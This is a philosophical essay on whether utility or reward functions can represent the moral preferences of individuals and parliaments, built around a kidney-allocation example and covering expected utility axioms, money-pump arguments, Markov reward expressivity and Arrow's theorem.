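# Do irrational people and parliaments have moral preferences that a utility function can represent?

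## What it means to have moral preferences that a number can represent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. One of its main tools is the utility function, a rule that gives each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, and some moral philosophers use them to describe what a person thinks is right. Both uses assume a preference ordering, which is a ranking of options from better to worse, with ties allowed. There are reasons to doubt that such a ranking always exists. Some come from moral psychology, which studies how people make moral judgements, and others from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one.

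A health official who has to rank patients for treatment may put one group first when a colleague asks her whom to save. If the colleague describes the same patients but asks whom to let die, her answers may imply a different order. Similarly, in a parliament, one majority may prefer the first of three bills to the second, another the second to the third, and yet another the third to the first. The official has made moral judgements and the members have cast moral votes, but it is unclear whether either the official or the parliament has a moral ranking.

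A small invented example makes the question easier to handle. A country has fewer donated kidneys than patients who need one, and it must adopt one of three policies:

- W: the patient who has waited longest comes first.
- L: the patient who would gain the most years of life comes first.
- S: the sickest patient comes first.

### Moral preferences and personal ones

A moral preference ranks options by how right they are, not by how much one wants them. If the official's brother has waited longest for a kidney, she may want W and still think L is right. The economist John Harsanyi called these two kinds of preference "ethical" and "subjective". In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he pointed out that someone who profits from an unequal distribution of income can morally disapprove of it and still prefer it, or even fight for it, without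 contradicting himself.

Two decades later, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) offered a test for telling personal preferences from moral ones. The official asks which policy she would choose if she had an equal chance of being any of the people it affects. Her personal preferences give extra weight to herself, her family and her friends, while her moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight. Harsanyi thought moral preferences might guide a person's thinking only at rare moments.

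This test builds a lot of moral theory into the definition. An official who favours W because she sees a place in the queue as a promise would have to show that W is also the best bet for a patient who could turn out to be anyone. The broader definition, a ranking by rightness, lets her count the promise directly.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that even two orderings were too few. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complained that economists expect one ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually chooses. Harsanyi's division separates some of these roles, but it has no obvious place for someone who gives up her own advantage out of commitment to her neighbourhood or class, which is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for all.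 Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, proposed rankings of rankings instead. The official might have one ordering of the kidney policies by how moral she thinks they are, another that matches her actual choices, another that tracks her own welfare including her sympathy for her brother, and another that tracks her interests without that sympathy. She can then rank these four orderings by her moral outlook, perhaps in that sequence, and so judge that her actual conduct falls short of the ideal but is better than self-interest. Sen allowed such a ranking of rankings to be incomplete. He also noted that her choices reveal at most one of the four orderings, and that finding out the rest takes introspection and conversation.

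### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose the official's moral ranking puts L above W and W above S. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent it, and so do 100, 7 and −4, because only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives two necessary conditions for such a representation. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. With a finite list of options, these conditions are also sufficient.

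Now suppose that she compares the policies two at a time and lets a different consideration decide each comparison. Between W and L she thinks about the promise implied by a queue and picks W. Between L and S she thinks about total benefit and picks L. Between S and W she thinks about urgency and picks S. A utility function $u$ for these judgements would need

$$u(W) > u(L) > u(S) > u(W),$$

which would make $u(W)$ greater than itself. No choice of numbers helps. The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a stronger conclusion from cases like this, by analogy with length: if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number of centimetres measured, and he thought that "preferred to" was in the same position. On his view, someone who seems to have cyclic preferences gives us reason to doubt our interpretation of her.

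Incomplete preferences are less of a problem. If the official can't compare L with S, a function can still give the higher number to the better option wherever she does have a view. But the function will also order L and S, so a reader can't recover her ranking from that function alone. Whether reflection could fill the gap depends on why it exists. If she hasn't thought about the comparison yet, reflection could lead her to a single answer, or it might lead her to any of several. But if she has no common measure for years of life and urgency, nothing will fill the gap.

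### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Rankings leave out how much better one policy is than another, which decision theorists measure using gambles. Suppose the official can keep W for certain, or refer the matter to a court that will impose L with probability $p$ and S with probability $1-p$. The value of $p$ at which she finds the two options equally good shows where W lies between S and L.

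The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned this idea into a theorem in 1944. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ be lotteries over the policies. Write $P \succcurlyeq Q$ for "P is at least as good as Q", $\succ$ for "better than" and $\sim$ for "equally good". The mixture $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R$ gives lottery $P$ with probability $\alpha$ and lottery $R$ otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

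- Completeness: for any $P$ and $Q$, either $P \succcurlyeq Q$ or $Q \succcurlyeq P$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $P \succcurlyeq Q$ and $Q \succcurlyeq R$, then $P \succcurlyeq R$.
- Continuity: if $P \succ Q \succ R$, then some $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 makes $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R \sim Q$. No option is so much better or worse than another that no odds could offset the difference.
- Independence: for any $R$ and any $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1, $P \succcurlyeq Q$ exactly when $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R \succcurlyeq \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)R$. Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better.

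An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $u$ on the policies such that

$$P \succcurlyeq Q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to policy $x_i$. Each sum is an expected utility, the average utility of a gamble's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

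Suppose the official is indifferent at $p = 0.7$. Set $u(L) = 1$ and $u(S) = 0$; then $u(W) = 0.7$. The step from S up to W is worth more than twice the step from W up to L. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a$ positive, so we could equally assign 110 to L, 80 to W and 10 to S, and the gaps would be 30 and 70 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the size of the unit are conventions, and only ratios of differences carry information. Harsanyi noted in 1955 that two people with identical preferences among gambles could therefore be at different absolute levels of utility, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to add up utilities across people.

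Whether the 0.7 measures anything moral is disputed. Critics such as John Rawls objected that these utility functions merely record attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied that the functions explain those attitudes by showing how much the outcomes matter to the person. In his example, a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Although $1,000 is only 200 times $5, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing his stake. This reply works well for someone spending his own money. But the kidney official might accept only good odds because she thinks it wrong to gamble with patients at all, and the theorem gives no way to separate that objection from how much better she thinks one policy is than another.

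Harsanyi assumed that moral preferences satisfy the axioms, rather than deriving the axioms from how people judge. His reason was that we should be at least as rational about the common interest as about our own. He also granted that human behaviour is seldom consistent enough to be fully rational. So his argument is about how the official ought to rank the policies, which may differ from how she does rank them.

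### Reward functions

A reward function scores each step an agent takes, and the agent is judged by the sum of the scores. A utility function can score a whole course of events at once, which makes it the more flexible of the two. Suppose there are two kidneys this month and two hospitals, A and B, and the official thinks it fair that each hospital gets one. Her utility function gives 1 to the sequences AB and BA, and 0 to AA and BB. Now try to reproduce this with a score $r_1$ for the first kidney and $r_2$ for the second. The totals for AB and BA together come to

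$$r_1(A) + r_2(B) + r_1(B) + r_2(A),$$

and the totals for AA and BB together contain exactly the same four terms. The fair pair can't come out ahead of the unfair pair. The remedy is to let the second score depend on where the first kidney went. A reward function can therefore express a concern for fairness over time only if the description of each step includes the relevant part of the past.

### Three senses of "has a utility function"

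Writers use the phrase "has a utility function" in at least three senses, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

In the weakest sense, an agent has a utility function if we can describe its behaviour as if it maximised one. This is trivially true of any agent if the function may range over histories, meaning complete records of everything that happened. Let $h^*$ be the actual history, and set $u(h^*) = 1$ and $u(h) = 0$ for every other history $h$. Whatever the agent did, it maximised $u$. The same is true of the official whose answers changed with the wording, the parliament with the circular majorities, and a stone that rolled down a hill. We can write the function down only after the events are over, and it excludes no behaviour in advance.

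In a more demanding sense, having such preferences means that the agent's choices form a consistent pattern. This is meaningful only once somebody has decided what counts as the same option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices are inconsistent if the options are described only as "apple" and "nothing", but consistent if taking the apple counts as a different option when it is the last piece of fruit.

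Experiments with money raise the same issue. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders were more likely to accept 2 out of 10 when the proposer's only alternative was to offer 0 than when it was to offer 5. The payoffs from accepting and rejecting were the same in both games, so no utility function over payoffs alone can explain the difference. Capraro and Perc explain it by a preference for following one's own standard of right and wrong. A responder with this preference may well judge a proposer who passed up an even split differently from one who couldn't offer it.

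Every redescription of this kind removes some apparent inconsistency, and allowing all of them leads back to the trivial function. So someone has to judge which differences could matter morally. It is plausible that it matters whether the proposer could have been fair. There is much less reason to count whether a question describes the same outcome by the patients who live or by those who die, and the official would probably agree if she saw her two answers side by side.

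In the strongest sense, an agent has a preference when something in the agent ranks the options and helps to produce the choice. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, held that preferences explain choices and that a utility function is a convenient way to represent them. He also distinguished actual preferences from informed ones, those a person would have if she had all the relevant information and used it fully. A patient who asks for a useless drug because he believes it cures his pneumonia has an informed preference for the drug that works. The official's case is harder, because she has the same facts under both wordings. Careful thought might lead her to one stable ranking. But some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and if that is true of her, there may be no earlier ranking for careful thought to recover.

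Whether a parliament has moral preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind attribute them to humans, and perhaps to higher animals, but not to institutions or machines, even when an institution's choices follow a consistent pattern. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in evaluating options and causing action, so they can attribute preferences to a parliament if the best explanation of its decisions requires them.

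## One person's moral views: when the theorems allow a utility or reward function

It is easier to judge whether a utility function can represent a parliament's moral preferences once we know whether it can represent one careful person's. Suppose the kidney official has all the facts, has taken as long as she likes, and gives the same answer however a colleague words the question. She may still break the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because several respectable moral views conflict with them. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set human irrationality aside because they distinguish stating a goal from how people behave when they pursue it. That distinction doesn't help here, since the conflict lies in the official's goal rather than in her behavior.

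### Completeness and small improvements

The official compares L, the policy of giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life, with S, the policy of giving them to the sickest. After long thought she judges neither to be better. She then considers L+, which is L with one extra week of life for one patient. L+ is clearly better than L, so if she found L and S equally good, she would have to find L+ better than S. But she still judges neither L+ nor S to be better, since it would be odd for one week to settle a question that years of life and the needs of dying patients had left open. Therefore she doesn't find L and S equally good. She has what decision theorists call a preferential gap between them, and her preferences violate completeness.

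In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options. Non-moral options can show the same pattern. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the argument but denies that such options are incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Completeness as defined here also fails on her view.

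Defenders of completeness can say that the official is just ignorant. Perhaps S is better than L by an amount worth several months of life, or L is better than S by that much, and she can't tell which. A week would then be too little to resolve her uncertainty. This explains the case well if there is a moral fact she doesn't know, but it is less convincing if she sees herself as setting priorities for her country, with no right answer to find.

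Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, makes completeness look less demanding by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A person then needs only a procedure for producing rankings, much as a calculator can add without a stored table of sums. This answers the objection that nobody could rank every possible pair of options, but it doesn't help with the official, who has already applied her procedure to L and S and got no ranking.

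Fortunately, an incomplete ranking can still be written down in numbers. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that someone who keeps the other axioms, in a suitable form, has a utility function that gives every better lottery a higher expected utility. As with the rankings of sure options discussed earlier, a reader can't tell from this one function where the gaps are. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, recovered the gaps by using a set $U$ of utility functions:

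$$P \succcurlyeq Q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ \ge\ \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i) \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Suppose the official's set contains two functions, one giving most weight to years of life and the other to urgency. W is the policy of serving the longest-waiting patient first.

| Policy | $u_1$ (mostly years of life) | $u_2$ (mostly urgency) |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 |
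| W | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| S | 0 | 1 |

The two functions rank L and S differently, so she has no ranking of the pair. Adding 0.001 to both of L's scores doesn't change that, which matches her reaction to the extra week. But she does prefer W to a coin toss between L and S, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions and W scores higher under both. So her ranking, though incomplete, still rules out choosing the toss over W.

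### Transitivity and long chains of trade-offs

Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), attacks transitivity with what he calls spectrum arguments. Most people judge that two years of torture would be less bad than a very slightly milder pain lasting three times as long. If the pain is made slightly milder again and its length tripled again, most people judge the result to be worse still. After enough steps, the pain is no stronger than the itch of a mosquito bite, but it lasts for an enormously long time. If "worse than" is transitive, these judgments imply that the itch is worse than the torture, yet almost everyone judges the torture to be worse.

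Temkin thinks different considerations matter in different comparisons. When we compare neighbouring pains on the spectrum, extra length can make up for slightly less intensity, but the pains at the two ends are so different that length hardly matters. The official's circular judgements about the kidney policies had the same structure. If Temkin is right, how good an option is depends on what we compare it with, so we can't give it a single number that holds in every comparison.

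In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome defends transitivity by pointing out that "better than" is the comparative of "good", as "heavier than" is of "heavy". He holds that every comparative is transitive because of its meaning, so at least one judgement along the spectrum must be false, however plausible it looks. The judgements most likely to be false are those about enormous lengths of time. Two years tripled twenty times is about seven billion years, and there is little reason to trust anyone's sense of how bad seven billion years of itching would be.

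I think the point about large numbers is stronger than the point about grammar, because Temkin can reply that whether "better, all things considered" works like "heavier" is itself in dispute. If Broome is right about betterness, the official has made a mistake somewhere, but her own ranking may still be intransitive, and she may have no idea which step to give up. If she already accepts preferential gaps, she can instead decline to judge either neighbour worse at some point along the spectrum. This breaks the chain and keeps her ranking transitive, but leaves it incomplete.

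### Continuity and absolute duties

Suppose the official holds that it is never right to kill one person for the sake of others, whatever the benefit. Compare three outcomes:

- P: ten patients receive kidneys from ordinary donations.
- Q: nine patients do.
- R: ten patients do, but a surgeon has killed someone to obtain one of the kidneys.

She ranks P above Q and Q above R. Continuity requires that some gamble between P and R, with neither outcome certain, be exactly as good as Q. But she thinks one more transplant can't justify any risk of R, however small, so no such gamble exists.

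A utility function can represent her duty when the options carry no risk. Let $b$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the benefit of an outcome. If outcomes that respect the duty score $b$ and outcomes that break it score $b-2$, every permitted outcome scores higher than every forbidden one. But when options carry risk, ranking them by expected score leads to the trade-off she rejects. As the chance of R shrinks towards zero, the gamble's expected score rises smoothly towards P's score and passes Q's on the way.

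Even without risk, there may be no utility function when two quantities both vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. Let $x$ measure how fully an outcome respects rights and $y$ how much benefit it brings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The official compares outcomes by $x$, and looks at $y$ only to break ties. This ordering is complete and transitive, and is called lexical because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. Suppose a function $u$ represented it. For each value of $x$, $u(x,1)$ would be greater than $u(x,0)$, leaving an interval between them. If $x$ is greater than $x'$, then $u(x,0)$ is greater than $u(x',1)$, so the intervals for different values of $x$ never overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so every real number from 0 to 1 would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible because fractions can be put in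 a numbered list and the real numbers from 0 to 1 can't, so no such $u$ exists.

This result matters less for a health ministry, which counts patients and days in whole numbers. Its list of possible outcomes is therefore finite, and any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list has a utility function. If the ministry needs to cover a continuum, it can represent each outcome by a list of numbers and compare the lists entry by entry. Bowling and colleagues credit Melvin Hausner (1953) with extending the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in this direction by dropping continuity.

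The harder problem for absolute duties is everyday risk. Surgeons who remove organs from dead donors rely on a diagnosis of death, and there is presumably a tiny chance that a diagnosis is wrong and the surgery kills the donor. If the official will accept no chance of that, she has to close the programme. She might instead forbid only policies whose risk exceeds a limit of, say, 1 in 1,000. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith objected to such limits in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), because acts that each fall below the limit can exceed it together. Ten decisions that each carry a risk of 1 in 2,000 are each allowed, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 200.

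A limit also violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example, adapted here. One policy gains 100 years of life with no risk of a killing. Another gains 300 years with a risk of 2 in 1,000. The riskier policy exceeds the limit, so the safe one is better. Now suppose there is an even chance that parliament will cancel the whole programme, whichever policy the official picks. The safe policy then gains 50 years on average, and the riskier one gains 150. The riskier policy's risk falls to 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit. It is now the better policy, although the only change was to mix both policies with the same third possibility at the same odds.

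An official with an absolute duty must therefore either refuse tiny risks or break a different axiom. That choice is uncomfortable but not contradictory. Gustafsson thinks all four axioms are requirements of rationality, but he says his argument for continuity is weaker than his arguments for the others.

### Independence and the fairness of a coin toss

An official has one kidney to give to either Ann or Ben, who need it equally badly, have waited equally long and would benefit equally. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to either of them. The economist Peter Diamond used a case with this structure in 1967, in a comment on Harsanyi's theorem about combining individual utilities.

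Write $a$ for "Ann gets the kidney" and $b$ for "Ben gets the kidney". The patients have equal claims, so $a \sim b$. Independence allows us to mix both sides with $b$ at even odds, which gives

$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 b \ \sim\ \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 b \ =\ b.$$

So the coin toss is exactly as good as giving the kidney to Ben outright. The official thinks the toss is better because it gives each patient a fair chance. Expected utility can't reflect that fairness, because it averages the values of the outcomes and the fairness isn't part of either outcome.

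Broome replies in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the fairness does belong to the outcomes once we describe them properly. Ben has been treated fairly if Ann gets the kidney after a coin toss, but not if the official simply hands it to her. These are different outcomes, and the official can give the fair one a higher utility. The toss is then a mixture of two fair outcomes and the direct choice is an unfair one, so independence no longer requires the toss and the direct choice to be equally good.

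I find this convincing as an account of what the official cares about, but it has drawbacks. Her utility function now depends on more than who gets which kidney. The theorem also assumes that she can rank every lottery over the new outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to get the kidney as the winner of a fair toss with Ben. She could never be offered that lottery, because a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair, so her preferences about it would be, in Gustafsson's term, non-practical.

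The most serious problem, as with the dinner guest and the last apple, is that somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Gustafsson proposes that we treat outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Under this rule, Ben's fair chance can count as a difference if it is reasonable to care about fairness. But then we have to decide what it is reasonable to care about before we can tell whether anyone has broken the axiom.

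### Rewriting duties as maximisation

Broome's move is an example of what philosophers call consequentialising, which turns a morality of duties into a ranking of outcomes. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes the method as taking whatever a theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and making it relevant to how good the outcome is. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. If the theory forbids it absolutely, James Dreier's version of the method gives a broken promise a negative weight with lexical priority over everything else, which again conflicts with continuity. Portmore claims that the method works for every plausible theory. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, had already asked whether expected value can represent a moral theory.

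If Portmore is right, the official can hold that queues are promises and still have a function to maximise. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that not every moral theory can be rewritten this way, even though he makes the task as easy as he can. He counts an entire possible world as an outcome, including the act itself and everything that led up to it, and he uses "the good" to mean whatever one ought to maximise. The ranking has to agree with the original theory only about which acts are right, and needn't explain why they are right. Even on these terms, he argues, a theory can be rewritten only if it meets three conditions, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance.

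Agent neutrality means there is one ranking of worlds for everybody. Suppose that, under some theory, each parent should put their own child first. If two parents want the same kidney for their children, they should aim for different worlds, and no shared ranking puts both worlds on top. This is a problem for someone who wants a single measure of goodness. It matters less for whether one person has a utility function, because each parent could have a separate one.

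Moral dilemmas are harder to represent with a utility function. Suppose an earlier official promised the same kidney to two patients. Some theories imply that the present official acts wrongly whichever patient she chooses. But if the right act is the one with the best outcome, and she has a finite number of options, at least one of them is always right. A utility function could give both options very low scores, but one would still score highest or both would tie for highest.

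Dominance has to ensure that a theory's verdicts in different choices fit one ranking. Some ordinary moral views don't seem to fit one. In a kidney version of a puzzle by the philosopher Joe Horton, a healthy woman may give a kidney to a stranger, but she may also decline, because the operation would be a great burden to her. Both acts are right, so if right means best, the ranking must place them equally. Now suppose she could also donate through an exchange that saves both the stranger and a second patient, with the same burden to her. Declining still seems permissible, and so does saving both. But saving only the stranger now seems wrong, since she could save another person with no extra burden. So declining must rank above saving only the stranger, although the two ranked equally before.

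A defender can reply that saving one person while passing over another is a different outcome from saving the only person one could. That seems fair here, because the second patient has a real complaint. But the more often defenders use this reply, the closer they come to the trivial utility function that fits any behaviour. Dreier and Martin Peterson nevertheless side with Portmore, according to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. By contrast, *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown, arguing that the method fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics if the rewritten theory must remain a substantive form of consequentialism.

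### Money pumps

Someone who grants that these moral views are attractive may still think it irrational to hold them, because a person who breaks the axioms can end up with less of what she values. Gustafsson opens his book with the example of a professor who has an offer of a full professorship at \$5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at \$6,000 because the pay is much better. He prefers an associate professorship at \$5,500 to that, because it has more prestige for only a little less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him \$20 for each of the three trades, so he ends up with his original offer and \$60 less. The dean can then offer him the same trades again.

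This version isn't very convincing, since the professor could look ahead. The official with circular judgements could do the same. She ranks W above L, L above S, and S above W, and W is in force. She knows that someone will offer her S in place of W, then L in place of S, and finally a delayed W in place of L. The delayed W comes a month late because of paperwork, so she ranks it slightly below W but still above L. Working backwards, she sees that she would take the delayed W over L at the last offer. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between keeping S and ending up with the delayed W, and she prefers S. So she accepts S, refuses the next trade and loses nothing.

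Gustafsson's improved version, the Upfront Money Pump, works even against someone who looks ahead. W is in force as before, and the official knows she will get up to three offers. The offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

1. The delayed W.
2. L.
3. S.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps W without delay. She again works backwards. At the third offer she would take S, because she ranks S above W. Refusing L at the second offer would therefore lead to S, and she prefers L to S, so she would take L. Refusing the delayed W at the first offer would then lead to L, and she prefers the delayed W to L, so she accepts it. Her patients lose a month, although she knew from the start that she could avoid the delay by refusing every offer.

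To conclude from this loss that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs further principles. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. A choice must depend only on the options that are still open, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. And if a set of preferences would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, it must be irrational to have those preferences in every situation. The official will probably never face such a series of offers, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant because rationality shouldn't depend on luck. If she only wants to know whether her judgements will harm her patients, however, the probability of facing such offers matters a great deal. The argument also doesn't show which of the three judgements she should give up.

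For incomplete preferences the dispute is closer. Suppose the official has a gap between L and S, and that delays of a month or two don't close it. L is in force. This time there are four offers, and again the offers stop once she accepts one:

1. L with a delay of one month.
2. L with a delay of two months.
3. S.
4. S with a delay of one month.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps L. At the fourth, she might either take the delayed S or keep L. Refusing S at the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the delayed S, which is worse, and can't get her anything she ranks above S, so a cautious person would take S. This makes the second offer a choice between L with a two-month delay and S, and she might pick either. So refusing the first offer could leave her with the two-month delay, and couldn't lead to anything better than L with a one-month delay. She accepts the first offer,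 and her patients wait an extra month without any benefit.

Thornley replies that she can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has refused S, she won't take the delayed S, so she knows that refusing the third offer means keeping L. And if she has refused a one-month delay, she won't accept a two-month one. She can safely refuse the first offer, since she will end with either L or S. This policy never makes her act against a preference, because it only settles choices between options she hadn't ranked.

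Gustafsson would object that the policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, because S is no longer available by the fourth offer and he regards options already given up as sunk costs. I think Thornley has the stronger position, at least on morality. People commonly think that past promises and refusals affect what they ought to do now, so a principle that makes the past irrelevant needs more defence here than in a discussion of trading. However, the policy doesn't help the official with circular judgements. She could follow it and keep W, but only by turning down S at the last offer when she ranks S above W. Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

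Thornley mainly disputed the claim, which had circulated among AI safety researchers, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose options that are worse by its own standards. He checked the theorems usually cited for this claim and found none that proves it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, includes nothing about losses. A critic replied in the comments with a short proof about an agent who puts a price on every switch from one state of the world to another. If nobody can extract money from this agent through a series of switches that ends where it began, its preferences contain no cycle of three states. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only excludes cycles, and the critic acknowledged that pricing every switch already assumes completeness. A follow-up post, *Let's look for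 coherence theorems*, states a precise version of the disputed claim and proves that it is false in general.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, but his argument against cycles doesn't. So if Thornley is right, money pumps give the official a reason to get rid of circular judgements but no reason to fill the gaps in her ranking, and they don't show that she must drop her absolute duty or her belief in fair coin tosses.

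### Reward functions and the memory of past decisions

Even if the official satisfies all four axioms, she may not have a reward function of the usual kind. With two kidneys and two hospitals, no pair of separate scores could make an even split the best option. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves more general results of this sort about Markov reward functions, which score each step by the current situation and action, regardless of what happened earlier. A designer may express a learning agent's task as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, or a ranking of the resulting courses of events. For each of these, there are tasks that no Markov reward function captures. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is fine so long as the agent sticks to it.

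Another of their examples has the same structure as the hospital rule. Alice wants Bob to take a different one of two actions in each of two situations. Any Markov reward function that makes both ways of doing this optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both situations.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, most with four situations and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In almost every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward function. The proportion that did have one fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Fairness rules often permit very different allocations, as long as each one treats people evenly. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that, for a given task and environment, produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.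 Alice needs to know the environment, because some tasks have a reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

Bowling and colleagues identified what a person's preferences need, beyond the four axioms, for a Markov reward function to exist. They rank histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Let $t$ be a step and $h$ the history that follows it. There must be a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that

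$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

An earlier step can add to the value of what follows or shrink it, but it can't change which continuation is better. A fifth axiom on preferences, called Temporal γ-Indifference, guarantees this.

Now consider a rule that no hospital should receive two kidneys in a row. Taken alone, a kidney for hospital A is as good as a kidney for hospital B, so $u(A) = u(B)$. After a first kidney for A, the formula gives

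$$u(AB) = r(A) + \gamma(A)\,u(B) \quad\text{and}\quad u(AA) = r(A) + \gamma(A)\,u(A).$$

These are equal whatever the reward and the discount. But the official thinks AB is fair and AA isn't. A utility function can represent her rule, so it satisfies the four original axioms, but it breaks the fifth.

The remedy is again to let rewards depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues note that any utility function over histories yields such a reward. The reward for each step is the change it makes to the utility of the history so far, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. For the hospital rule, the official needs to remember only which hospital received the previous kidney.

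Other fairness rules need much more memory. If no patient may be passed over more than twice, the description of each step must include how many times each person on the list has been passed over. If people's claims depend on everything that has happened to them, it must include their whole medical and administrative history, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. One solution is for the official to keep the records and hand out the scores, which will be only as accurate as her records. Whoever carries out the allocation then needn't be able to calculate the scores.

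She could also use several reward functions at once. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), some collection of Markov rewards can characterise any set of acceptable behaviours, provided that none of the behaviours involves chance. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra range requires violating at least one of the axioms. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues accept that violation because they deny that rationality requires this kind of global consistency.

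## A parliament's preferences: what the theorems on voting and weighting allow

Even if every member of a parliament has a complete and transitive moral ranking, the parliament may not have one. Suppose three equally large blocs rank the kidney policies W (longest wait first), L (most years of life gained) and S (sickest first) differently.

| Bloc | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | L | S |
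| 2 | L | S | W |
| 3 | S | W | L |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer W to L, blocs 1 and 2 prefer L to S, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer S to W. This is a majority cycle, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The official's preferences formed the same cycle when she let a different consideration decide each comparison, and no utility function fits either case. She had reason to suspect a mistake in her thinking, but the parliament's cycle arose without anyone making one.

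The parliament still has to adopt a policy. Suppose the speaker puts two of the policies to a vote, and then puts the winner against the third. Whichever policy the speaker holds back for the final vote becomes law. If W meets L first, W wins and then loses to S. If L meets S first, L wins and then loses to W. If S meets W first, S wins and then loses to L.

Members who look ahead can change the result, but it still depends on the order of votes. If W meets L first, with S held back, bloc 1 can see that W, its favourite, would then lose to S, its least favourite, whereas L would beat S. So bloc 1 votes for L, which becomes law. With the same foresight, S wins if W is held back, and W wins if L is held back. How often real parliaments meet such cycles has to be learned from their voting records, but because cycles are possible, majority rule doesn't guarantee a ranking.

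### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules might do better. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that takes the members' rankings and returns a ranking for the whole body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed.
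- Weak Pareto: if every member ranks one option above another, so does the body.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the body always shares, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the body's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Despite its name, this is different from the independence axiom about lotteries.

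Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

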